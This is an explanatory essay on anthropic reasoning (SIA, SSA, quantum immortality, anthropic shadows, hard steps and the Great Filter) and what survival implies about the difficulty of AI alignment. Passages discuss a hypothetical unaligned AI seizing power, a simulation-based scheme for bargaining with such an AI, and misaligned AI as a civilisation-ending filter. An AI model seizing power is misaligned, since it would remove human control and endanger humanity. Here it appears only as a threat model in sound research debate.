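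The philosopher can learn from calculation, and needs fewer results than one might expect. Suppose a computer that gives the right parity 99 per cent of the time reports an even number. The philosopher's odds that the number is odd fall from a trillion to one to about ten billion to one, so the philosopher insists that the computer has made a mistake. If the errors are independent, the odds are about one to one after six such reports, and more than 90 to 1 that the number is even after a seventh. But the philosopher will still dismiss early results that would convince everyone else.

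Adelstein and Carlsmith both answer that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in it, and would otherwise think the two results equally likely, should give the even number a probability of about 5 per cent, which is easily enough to justify running the computer. This makes the philosopher less arrogant in practice, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is right, since one could defend any theory with absurd consequences in the same way.

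Adelstein also defends the reasoning itself, using an example in which an enormous number of eggs could each hatch into a person, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. You exist, so your egg hatched, which seems to be excellent evidence that they all did. Adelstein argues that anyone who accepts this should accept what the philosopher says about the cosmos. The comparison requires a fixed stock of eggs, one of which was yours before any hatched. Someone who prefers SSA will reply that no such stock of possible people exists, and that the example already includes the assumption SIA depends on.

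A more damaging reply is that SSA leads to equally presumptuous conclusions. Häggström's *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) changes a few details of Bostrom's case. Humanity has learned that it is alone in the universe and has ended every risk of early extinction. The two theories disagree about how long the universe will last, and so about how many people there will ever be, with the same two totals as before. A philosopher who uses SSA concludes that the theory with *fewer* people is a trillion times as likely, because otherwise we would be extraordinarily early. If this philosopher and Bostrom's changed places, neither would adjust the physicists' odds. Häggström concludes that we are still confused about anthropic reasoning and will probably have to accept something unpalatable whichever approach we take.

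The two philosophers can even swap roles within a single story. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* follows a woman who uses SSA and at first defers to the cosmologists. The cosmologists then discover where our planet is under each theory. She now knows she is not one of the extra people the larger theory predicts, so she becomes virtually certain that theory is false. Her presumptuous colleague, who uses SIA, goes back to having no opinion. Under SIA, only people in your situation count, and once you know where you are, both theories predict the same number of them.

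Adelstein also imagines archaeologists finding strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived, all very much like us. A philosopher who uses SSA tells them their data must be wrong, because it would be too great a coincidence for us to live so late if so many people had lived before us.

These cases show that both theories can override scientists, but Adelstein thinks SSA is worse because it also affects predictions about future events. In one example, a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and humanity faces few other dangers. Suppose that a thousand times as many people will ever live if the world survives as if it is destroyed. Under SSA, with all of them in the reference class, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of 47. Under SIA, the larger population makes it more likely that you exist but less likely that you live this early.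 These effects cancel, so the probability stays at 1 in 50. SIA can still make a person very confident that some unlikely past event led to a large population. Adelstein finds that acceptable, since people often infer unlikely past events from present evidence.

Carlsmith agrees that the presumptuous philosopher is a bad result, but suspects it is worth accepting, because avoiding it with SSA leads to reference classes that nobody can define and to unjustified confidence about how a fair coin will land before it is tossed. He compares it to conclusions in ethics that look unpleasant on their own but follow from a simple theory that works well elsewhere. He does not claim that SIA is correct, and hopes that someone will find a better theory.

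How much this matters for alignment depends on how much the populations differ in size. In Bostrom's case they differ by a factor of a trillion. In the third column of the table, the universe where alignment is easy has only 1.9 times as many people as the one where it is hard, which is why SIA and the wider form of SSA give 90 and 48. Under either theory, a survivor would be almost sure that alignment was easy. If survival led to a vast future population, the gap between the two figures would widen, but only because SSA's figure would change. Under SIA, a person who knows that they live soon after the danger can ignore everyone who lives much later, because those people are not in the same situation.

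SIA makes a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many people, if that is possible at all. Carlsmith counts this among SIA's worst features, and thinks it is even worse that SIA then has no clear way to compare infinite universes. In an infinite universe, infinitely many planets survive whether alignment is easy or hard, so the totals no longer favour either hypothesis. Comparing the number of survivors in a typical region of a given size recovers the 90 to 1. That seems a natural way to count, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from SIA.

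## Can someone who expects to survive whatever happens conclude that alignment is easy?

The survivors in the earlier examples looked back on a danger, but the economist James Miller asked what someone should believe before a danger they are certain they will survive. His puzzle is for people who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone and who also believe in quantum immortality, the claim that, if many worlds exist, you should expect to find yourself in a branch where you survive. Miller and Turchin described the puzzle in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Quantum Immortality*, and followed it with a journal article (Turchin and Miller, 2025).

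### The sleeper and the seven coins

You guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know, and go to sleep. During the night an experimenter tosses seven coins, and quantum events determine how they land. You live if your guess is right or if all seven coins land heads, a 1 in 128 chance. Otherwise the experimenter kills you in your sleep.

Suppose you wake up and want to know how confident to be in your guess. Imagine 1,280 people who each go through an experiment like this one. About 128 guess right, and all of them live. The other 1,152 guess wrong, and about nine of those live because of the coins. So 128 of the 137 survivors guessed right, and a survivor who reasons by Bayes' rule should be about 93 per cent confident.

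This is unremarkable if you thought you would probably die. Your chance of waking up was 137 in 1,280, or 10.7 per cent. Waking up would justify 93 per cent confidence in the guess, and not waking up would mean the guess was wrong. Since 93 per cent of 10.7 per cent is 10 per cent, your average confidence across the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, equals the confidence you started with. This is always true of a consistent reasoner, because otherwise the reasoner could predict which way their opinion would move.

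A believer in quantum immortality can't make these probabilities consistent. They are certain they will wake up, and they know the calculation will then give a 93 per cent chance that the guess was right. Anyone who is certain that tomorrow they will be 93 per cent confident, and with good reason, should be 93 per cent confident today. But at bedtime they have learned nothing about pi, and the guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

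In Miller's AI version, a pessimist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are wrong about the danger and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity gets extremely lucky. The luck varies between branches, but the danger is the same in all of them. If the pessimist is sure to survive, which explanation should they expect to be true? Turchin and Miller conclude that anyone who holds both beliefs has to reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it.

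The puzzle carries over to AI only if we also assume that nobody can survive a complete failure of alignment. Quantum immortality implies only that one observer survives, and an AI that killed almost everyone else might keep that person alive to experiment on.

### Four answers

You could refuse to estimate why you will survive. Miller and Turchin point out that this creates a practical problem for investors, because a long-term investment pays off only if humanity survives. If the pessimists are right about how powerful AI will become, and humanity gets lucky, shares in a company that relies heavily on AI should do very well. They should do less well if the pessimists are wrong because AI stalls at around human level. An investor who won't estimate which kind of survival is more likely has no basis for deciding whether to buy the shares.

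A bolder answer is to accept the 93 per cent at bedtime. This amounts to foreseeing a digit of pi, and you would be just as confident in any other digit if you had guessed it instead. With twenty coins instead of seven, your confidence would rise above 99.999 per cent, although the extra coins have nothing to do with pi.

One reader of the post defended this kind of foresight by imagining a genie who tells a trader that they will become immortal. The reader argued that if this would be a good reason to bet that war will break out over Taiwan and slow AI down, then so would learning that quantum immortality is true. The comparison fails because the genie could have given a different answer. A genie who knew the sleeper's fate would be certain to predict survival if the guess was right, but would do so only one time in 128 if it was wrong, so the prediction would be strong evidence that the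 guess was right. If quantum immortality is true, the sleeper can expect to survive whatever they guess, so learning that it is true gives no evidence about the digit.

The third answer is that you should expect the coins to save you. Your guess is probably wrong, so you will probably wake up in a branch where all seven coins landed heads. You remain 10 per cent confident in the digit, but you have to treat seven heads in a row as about 90 per cent likely. Miller and Turchin extend the idea to what they call a "future anthropic shadow", in which people see signs today of the luck that will save them later. Their example is the rising risk of a war over Taiwan, which could destroy chip factories and slow AI down. The name is a little confusing, because the original anthropic shadow concerns the past.

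Finally, you could deny that you are certain to wake up, and then the numbers balance again. A critic in the discussion argued that death deserves no special treatment. Someone who has never received a fedora could equally suppose that they can only ever experience branches without one, and their whole life would fit this theory. Turchin replied that the many-worlds interpretation implies that some branch contains a survivor, whereas nothing in physics supports the fedora rule. But many-worlds also implies that some branch contains no fedora. Anyone who claims you are certain to wake up still has to show that you should be certain of finding yourself in the branch where you survive.

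That step depends on a view of personal identity. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) lists two main assumptions behind this kind of immortality: that the universe is very large, though not necessarily because of quantum effects, and that a copy of you counts as you.

Of the four answers, a committed believer has most reason to choose the third. If you were certain to survive whether or not your guess was right, waking up has a likelihood ratio of 1. Quantum immortality therefore gives no reason to think that alignment is easy, and it removes the evidence that survival would otherwise provide. Even partial belief removes most of that evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a theory on which you were certain to wake up is true, and you expect the ordinary chances of waking if it is false. On waking, you should be only about 18 per cent confident in your guess.

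### Paths and final states

Turchin attributes the gap between 93 and 10 per cent to two ways of counting. You can look only at the final states and treat yourself as a random survivor. Most survivors guessed right, so you probably did too. Or you can follow your own path through the experiment. You then have a 10 per cent chance of being on the path with a right guess, and surviving doesn't change that figure, because you are sure to survive on either path.

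The same choice arises when a machine copies people. If the machine produces ten copies of you at once, you might give yourself a one in ten chance of being any particular one. If it instead makes each copy from the previous one, and you treat every step as an even split, your chance of being the tenth copy is 1 in 1,024.

Turchin thinks both methods have a drawback. Counting final states lets you predict a digit of pi. Following paths makes your probabilities depend on a history that nobody could detect by examining the finished copies. A commenter saw nothing wrong with the second result. Suppose a coin toss determines whether you draw from a bag holding one red ball or a bag holding a thousand blue ones. You should expect red half the time, although only one ball in 1,001 is red. Probabilities normally depend on the process that leads to a result, so counting the possible results can give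 the wrong answer.

Gathering all the survivors has a further problem when the guess is about a digit of pi. You made one guess and pi is the same in every branch, so the surviving versions of you either all guessed right or all guessed wrong. As in the earlier case of many planets with one difficulty, a reference class that contains only survivors gives no evidence either way.

Turchin also applies the idea of a future shadow to mathematics. Wars and chip shortages happen only in some branches, but if alignment is easy, it is easy for every civilisation. Someone guaranteed to survive might therefore expect to live in a universe where alignment is easy everywhere, and to see early signs of this, such as diminishing returns in AI progress or an alignment method that works better than expected. Turchin calls this a "logical anthropic shadow" and describes it as a much stronger claim than the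 local kind. He and Miller admit they have not proved the local claim either.

He compares the logical version to reasoning by SIA in the Incubator. SIA favours easy alignment because easy alignment produces more survivors. But someone who considers survival certain either way, and doesn't care how many branches contain survivors, can't use that argument. If an alignment method works better than expected, that is evidence about alignment without any appeal to a shadow.

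### The costs of rejecting quantum immortality

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to reject quantum immortality. O'Brien (2025) argues in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that supporters of many worlds can do this, but that some of them would have to give up other views they hold. The argument is aimed at those who want to explain everything, including people, in terms of the quantum state and little else. These are mainly the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, who all deny that many worlds gives anyone reason to expect to survive.

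O'Brien first considers someone who has already survived an experiment that was very likely to kill them. Papineau says their survival does not support the many-worlds interpretation. If the interpretation is true, somebody is certain to survive, but the survivor has learned something more specific, "I survived", which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. O'Brien notes that the philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning to argue against explaining fine-tuning by a multiverse. According to White, many universes make it likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. If Papineau's argument succeeds, so does White's, yet Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all shown sympathy for the multiverse explanation.

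The second problem concerns personal identity. If being the same person over time consists only of having continuous memories and psychology, then after the experiment "I" can refer only to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" would be a tautology. You could learn something from it only if there were a further fact about which of the future people was going to be you, and Carroll explicitly rejects such facts.

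Carroll argues that when the danger still lies ahead, you should not ignore the branches where you die, because they are as real as the others. Papineau accuses people who expect to survive whatever happens of carrying the survivor's certainty back to a time when survival had, for example, only a 50 per cent chance. O'Brien replies that these people are answering a different question. The standard quantum probabilities apply to what will happen, but they are asking what their future selves will experience, and only branches that contain such selves bear on that. O'Brien argues that calling it irrational to care only about this second question requires a rule about what people ought to value, which physics does not supply.

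O'Brien tells a story about cheap fusion reactors to show that the believers' attitude is easier to live with. After the reactors have run for more than twenty years, a new physical theory passes every test and implies that they should have triggered vacuum decay almost at once. Many people are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades, and most eventually accept quantum immortality. People initially suspect that the theory is wrong, and give up that suspicion only when nobody finds a better theory. But as with the earlier quantum device that failed to kill its owner, someone who reasons by Bayes' rule would strongly suspect a mistake, however many tests the theory had passed.

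O'Brien limits the argument to deaths that happen at the same moment as the quantum event that causes them, leaving no time to wonder which branch one is in. Vacuum decay may fit that description, but a catastrophe caused by AI probably would not, since people could spend hours or years in a branch where it was already too late. Even someone who accepts quantum immortality, because they find the consequences O'Brien describes of rejecting it too hard to accept, gains no reason for confidence about alignment.

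### Computing by survival

In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson works out what people could compute if they could take their own survival for granted. He begins with a supposedly surefire way to win the lottery, which is to buy a ticket and arrange to die if it loses, so that anyone who survives has won. He then replaces the lottery with a mathematical problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. You pick a possible solution at random, check it, and die if it is wrong. If you ignore every outcome in which you die, you have solved the problem in one attempt.

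This fails if the problem has no solution, because then every choice is fatal. Aaronson fixes this by adding a dummy answer that always lets you live but that you are extremely unlikely to pick. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate solutions and you pick the dummy with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. If exactly one candidate is correct, you pick it with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so among the outcomes where you live, it is about 2¹⁰⁰ times as common as the dummy. If none is correct, you live only by picking the dummy. So a survivor can look at their answer and be practically certain whether the problem has a solution.

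Computer scientists call this operation postselection. Aaronson showed that a quantum computer with postselection could solve every problem in a class called PP, which includes deciding whether at least half of all possible inputs satisfy some condition. Researchers think PP is much larger than the class of problems an ordinary computer with postselection could solve. Aaronson also used postselection to give a simpler proof of a theorem about PP that had settled a question open for twenty years.

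Neither real computers nor people can discard their failures. As Aaronson notes, most of us do not accept that people may assume they will survive when making a decision. Otherwise, you could jump off a building and consider only the cases where there happens to be a trampoline below. If assuming survival would let anyone with a lethal device solve problems that no known method has solved, that is a strong reason to distrust the assumption as a guide to what will happen.

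The dummy answer in this procedure plays the same part as Miller's seven coins, since it lets you survive even if the problem has no solution. Selection by survival can pick out the branches where someone happened to choose a good answer, because the choice varies from branch to branch, but it can't make a solution exist. A believer who is about to start the procedure expects to survive either way, so they can't infer from this that the problem has a solution. They find out only by looking at the answer they end up with. Similarly, if a good training method for alignment exists, researchers in some branches may find it by luck, but a guarantee of survival would not show that there is one to find.

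### How much the outcome varies between branches

In Miller's puzzle, the coins save one branch in 128. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI, the share of branches that would survive even if alignment were hard. Three researchers came to debate that figure because of an argument about a different question.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposed that if humanity ever controls a large part of the universe, it should simulate civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. Any simulated AI that seized power but left the people alive would receive ten real planets. An AI that seized power in our world could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare us. The plan depends on some civilisations like ours succeeding at alignment, since only they could hand over the planets.

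Nate Soares of MIRI had already objected to plans of this kind. Soares pointed out that someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival need not think that one branch in five survives. They might see a 20 per cent chance that nearly all branches survive and an 80 per cent chance that nearly none do. Soares suspected that the outcome was already settled in this way. If survival needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with an even chance, only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches would survive, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they would struggle to pay for a single star on behalf of the branches that failed.

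Matolcsi doubted that the world was so predictable. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip production, and some country might meanwhile legalise a technology that produced better researchers. Matolcsi also questioned counting branches from today, because an AI only has to believe that civilisations roughly like ours sometimes succeed, and those might have split from ours two hundred years ago.

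In the comments on the post, Matolcsi added that Soares's view seemed inconsistent with working on AI safety at all. Quantum events affect which children are born. If all the quantum events of the past fifty years could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then no individual's career could change it by more than that, and Soares would do more good by paying for malaria nets. Matolcsi made a similar argument about a single year, in which illness, death or scandal might remove an important researcher in some branches but not others.

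Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, put numbers on the argument. If the risk would be one in ten billion higher had Soares never existed, then a single quantum event can change the risk by at least that much, because one about 35 years ago could have prevented his birth. That is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over ten years, perhaps ten events could give Soares an extra week of good health. A week is about a thousandth of a twenty-year career, so this would still reduce the risk by about one in ten trillion.

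Soares conceded much of this for long periods, since 75 quantum events spread over fifty years could replace a large part of the population. He said that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the price of a star, not an estimate of humanity's chances. But his best guess was that if Earth was heading for failure, saving it would take more than 75 lucky events from now on, though he had not studied the question closely. About his own work, he replied that people have reason to act even in a fully deterministic universe, as long as they don't know how things will turn out. He thought his choices mattered because of the worlds in which survival depended on them.

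The two sides were partly talking about different averages. Greenblatt admitted that his argument was untidy because it averaged over unknown logical facts, some of which would make Soares's work very useful and others useless. An average effect of one in ten billion might come entirely from the possibility that alignment is moderately difficult. Soares was asking what share of branches would survive given that humanity is on course to fail. The argument about births and illnesses shows that luck can matter, but not that it would save many branches if the logical facts were very unfavourable.

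For someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, survival is stronger evidence that alignment is easy if this share of branches is small. But the probability they give to surviving hard alignment also depends on what they don't know about the world. Soares, for example, was unsure how sensibly governments would respond to warnings. Even if governments respond the same way in nearly every branch, someone who doesn't know what that response will be should count a good one as a way humanity could survive hard alignment. The chance of survival they use could therefore be far higher than 2⁻⁷⁵.

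A believer in quantum immortality needs only one branch in which they survive, however rare, and there is almost certainly at least one. Suppose a computation fails only if cosmic rays flip 200 particular bits, and each bit independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flipped. The chance of failure is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. On the many-worlds interpretation, a branch where the computation fails still exists, but no engineer would design a machine on the assumption that it will end up in that branch.

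### Planning for survival without expecting it

It often makes sense to plan only for the cases in which you survive. Miller's investor does this when choosing shares that will have value only if humanity survives. O'Brien compares it to asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one. You can answer without believing that you will have a child, and you can ignore every future in which you don't.

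The method fails when the choice affects whether you survive, or when you care about the futures you have left out. A commenter on Miller's puzzle imagined a person who accepts any bet that pays a little extra if a quantum coin lands heads and kills them if it lands tails. Such a person would feel they were always winning while dying in nearly every branch. Turchin, who takes quantum immortality seriously, agreed that accepting such bets would be a bad policy to recommend.

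Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, shows how easily planning can turn into prediction. He assumes that human-level AI is close and dangerous, and that alignment is hard. He also adopts the strong self-sampling assumption, the version of SSA that samples moments in observers' lives instead of whole observers. Because worlds that survive contain far more observers than worlds that die, and may remember or simulate their own past, he infers that we probably live in a world that survives. Since alignment is hard, he reasons that something else has to save it, and he suggests a disaster before the early 2030s that delays AI without killing everyone.

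Karlin's two main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips, and an act of bioterrorism that turns the world against AI. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear one by several decades. He also wonders whether Taiwan's unlikely rise as the centre of chip manufacturing was part of the pattern. But he acknowledges that the argument could fail if the sampling assumption is false, if AI turns out to align itself, or if AI is still decades away.

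An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two uses of such an argument. Suppose war has a 15 per cent chance of coming before advanced AI, and humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving AI if there is a war and a 10 per cent chance if there is not. Then 3 per cent of all histories include both war and survival, and 8.5 per cent include survival without war, so about 26 per cent of the surviving histories include a war. An investor who cares only about returns after the danger should use 26 per cent. Someone deciding whether to move away from Taipei should use 15 per cent, because a war would hurt them whether or not humanity later survived AI.

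Treating 26 per cent as the chance of war requires assuming that survival is already settled, and the sampling rule doesn't easily justify that assumption. The present moment comes before the danger, and it occurs once in a history whether that history ends in survival or extinction. Future people could change the odds of being in a surviving world if many of them had experiences just like ours, so Karlin's argument depends on the appeal to memories and simulations.

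The LessWrong commenter Ape in the coat called the whole idea "literal magic". The commenter said that nobody would have taken it seriously if Karlin had written that God protects our civilisation from extinction, and that giving the protection a technical name doesn't make it more credible. A theory that implies we live in a world of unbroken prophecy is probably wrong.

Turchin was more sympathetic but thought the proposed five-year delay was far too short. For the argument to work, the people who lived after the war would have to greatly outnumber those who lived before it and still be unable to build advanced AI. Turchin thought this would take about a thousand years at roughly today's level of civilisation, and suggested that constant drone attacks on chip factories and large computing centres might produce such a world.

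Karlin advises readers to plan for a war between great powers, perhaps by arranging a long stay in Latin America, but not to become paranoid. The ordinary risk of war may be enough to justify those plans. He adds that no bunker would protect anyone from a misaligned superintelligence, but that, happily, the anthropic shadow suggests we will avoid one. This reassurance has no independent support, because it depends entirely on assuming in advance that we survive.

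## What has the same reasoning said about how hard it is for intelligent life to arise and last?

Scientists and philosophers worked through much of this reasoning while asking how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve, before anyone applied it to alignment. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter put the selection effect in Bayesian terms. Observers on Earth will find life there whether its origin was easy or hard, so Carter gave the existence of life on Earth a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, which means it favours neither.

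Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, responds by appealing to the problem of old evidence, which also arose when Einstein explained the already known orbit of Mercury. On this view, we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it appeared, and it was more probable if life starts easily. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts this answer and uses it to set a lower limit on the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy.

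Whitmire's answer works well if life could have begun only on Earth. But if there are enough planets, life will begin somewhere under either hypothesis, and nobody was around beforehand to pick out Earth. The prisoner before the firing squad, by contrast, knew who he was before the shots. Carter's argument is therefore harder to dismiss than the claim that the prisoner learns nothing from surviving.

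### Did evolution find intelligence easily?

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out that this assumes evolution did not need extraordinary luck. They compared one possibility, in which many simple algorithms produce intelligence and it evolves on most planets with life, with another, in which such algorithms are rare, no path of small improvements leads to them, and intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Which possibility is true depends on the space of possible algorithms, so the answer is the same on every planet, as it is for the mathematical part of alignment's difficulty.

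Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence doesn't help us judge how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve if the reference class contains only evolved intelligent beings. Similarly, in the example of alignment on many planets, our survival didn't help us judge how hard alignment is when the reference class contained only survivors.

SIA multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis over the hard one by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the easy hypothesis implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many people in our situation. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false.

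However, SIA favours the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible, because more people would then see what we see. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If it were very common, another civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans appeared.

### Evidence that observers did not need

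People who use SSA can still learn from parts of Earth's history that weren't necessary for intelligent observers to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example. If, before looking at Earth, we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on all planets with observers like us or on only 1 per cent of them, then finding it on Earth makes the odds 100 to 1 that it exists on all of them.

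Several animals evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have good memories and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved without clever octopuses or crows, so the fact that we can only observe a history that produced us doesn't explain why we find them. Their existence suggests that evolving a fairly complex mind from a simple nervous system was not extremely hard.

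This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the traits that all these animals inherited from a common ancestor. Nervous systems like theirs evolved only once, so the first one could have required any amount of luck. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that a shared ancestor already had. Human and octopus intelligence might both depend on an equally obscure inherited trait.

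No other species has reached human-level intelligence. That might mean the last stage of getting there is very hard, or that the first species to do it prevents others from following. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool user. They also warn that an octopus brain may work in a way that evolution can't extend to human level, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess but can't do other intellectual work.

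### Hard steps

Carter's second argument was based on timing. Intelligent life on Earth took roughly half the time he thought the sun would allow. He saw no reason why the average time intelligence takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If the average were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. If it were much longer, intelligence would never evolve on almost all planets, but on the few where it did, it would appear within the time available and often near the end. Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

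He proposed that our evolution had depended on one or more "hard steps", which Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines as essential steps that are against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose n such steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. If these chances are r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability of completing all the steps by time T is approximately

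P ≈ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) × Tⁿ / n!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. With five hard steps, doubling the time makes success about 32 times as likely.

The difficulty of the steps affects only the part in brackets, which is the same for every possible set of dates and so cancels out among planets that succeed. The dates behave like n points placed at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, with each gap averaging T/(n + 1) in length. If one step is a thousand times harder than another, successful planets are a thousand times rarer, but on those planets both steps take the same time on average.

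The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about people who open all five. In one such success, the times might be about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You could guess which two locks were easiest, but you couldn't tell the other three apart, even though their average times range from 1 to 100 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would look the same as those three.

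So survivors can't tell how hard a hard step was from how long it took, but they can estimate how many there were. If a planet completes n hard steps while it is habitable, the chance that it does so in the first four-fifths of that period is 0.8ⁿ. With seven steps the chance is 21 per cent, which matches a calculation by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With a hundred it is about two in ten billion. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which puts us about four-fifths of the way through, so our history is unlikely to have contained hundreds of hard steps. Carter first suggested one or two, when he thought life had another five billion years. A shorter habitable future allows more, and by 2007 he was considering five or six.

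Shulman and Bostrom also inferred that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This limits how many extremely unlikely discoveries could separate an ape's brain from a human one, but a single step could still have been arbitrarily hard.

### A history without hard steps

Carter assumed that nothing in the environment had delayed our arrival. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that geologists can easily think of such delays. Humans need more than half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, so humans could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. They may have evolved fairly quickly once conditions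 were suitable.

The usual candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first species to make a breakthrough may fill the available niche and stop others from repeating it, or other lineages may have made the same breakthrough and died out without leaving recognisable traces. For example, about 100 million years ago the ancestors of an amoeba turned captured bacteria into structures for photosynthesis, much as the ancestors of plants had done. Until they found this amoeba, scientists had long thought that complex cells had done this only once. Only three species of this kind are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would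 probably know nothing about them.

Mills and colleagues propose testing Carter's model, which they do not claim to have refuted, with telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of distant planets. If there were no hard steps, planets like Earth should often develop oxygen-rich air, and old ones should often have detectable technology.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that each step may well have waited for the right conditions, but that this doesn't explain why the candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, or why Earth has a similar amount of habitable time left. Without hard steps, he sees no explanation except a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why the universe looks empty if planets like ours usually produce civilisations.

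The spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, and the emptiness of the sky is the stronger part of Hanson's reply. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, and a single history should be quite irregular. If five hard steps occur at random dates, the longest gap between them is, on average, about eight times the average length of the shortest. Mills and colleagues found that the actual gaps differ only by a factor of two or three, which is more regular than the model predicts.

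### The Great Filter

A civilisation with slow spacecraft could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy has existed for about 100 times that long. Yet astronomers see no sign that anyone has crossed it. In 1998 Hanson concluded that some step, or combination of steps, between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. If most of it is behind us, humanity was very lucky to get this far, but if most of it is ahead, nearly every civilisation like ours fails to spread.

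By this reasoning, fossils on Mars would be bad news, because they would suggest that life begins easily and that the main obstacle comes later. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) adds that discovering alien life would be worse news the closer that life was to our own stage of development.

An empty sky is not much evidence by itself that the filter lies ahead, because life may be extraordinarily rare. Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often life begins differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

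Katja Grace argued in a 2010 thesis that SIA changes this conclusion. Hanson explains the idea in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds, each containing three planets. In the first world, the filter stops most planets before life begins, so only one produces intelligence. In the second, it stops them between simple life and intelligence, and again only one succeeds. In the third, all three planets produce intelligence, and the filter comes before they can colonise space. If the three worlds are equally likely at first, SIA gives the third a probability of three-fifths, because it has three of the five civilisations at our stage. Hanson had previously relied on SIA to avoid the doomsday argument. After Grace's argument, he drastically raised his estimate of extinction risk and became more eager to build better refuges.

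With realistic numbers, the shift is much larger. In an example from Xu, the chance that a given star produces a civilisation that later spreads between galaxies is about one in ten billion. The chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage could be anything from one in ten billion to one, with each power of ten equally likely. Initially, the probability that more than a tenth of stars produce a civilisation like ours is 10 per cent. SIA weights each possibility by the number of such civilisations, which raises this probability to 90 per cent. In that case, any civilisation at our stage would have less than a one in a billion chance of spreading. The example ignores that so many nearby civilisations would probably be visible, so the real shift must be smaller.

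In *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace argues that SSA also points to larger obstacles ahead. If the reference class includes people who live after the main dangers, a severe future filter makes people at our stage a larger share of that class, as in the doomsday argument. If the class also includes our less intelligent ancestors and their counterparts elsewhere, SSA favours small obstacles in the past as well, because a severe early filter would leave observers at our stage greatly outnumbered by earlier creatures. Shulman and Bostrom's SSA result about intelligence therefore depends on leaving such creatures out.

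An early supporter of Grace's argument withdrew that support in *sia wont doom you*, arguing that it ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and seeing no other civilisations is less surprising if they have only recently had time to develop. This weakens the inference that a filter exists, but doesn't obviously remove it, because many stars are billions of years older than the sun.

### Could misaligned AI be the filter?

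Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can settle other planets, and so last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic assumptions about how often civilisations arise, his version of the Drake equation puts the number in the galaxy at any given time at about 0.01 times their typical lifespan in years. The result is one or two civilisations, which fits the failure to detect any.

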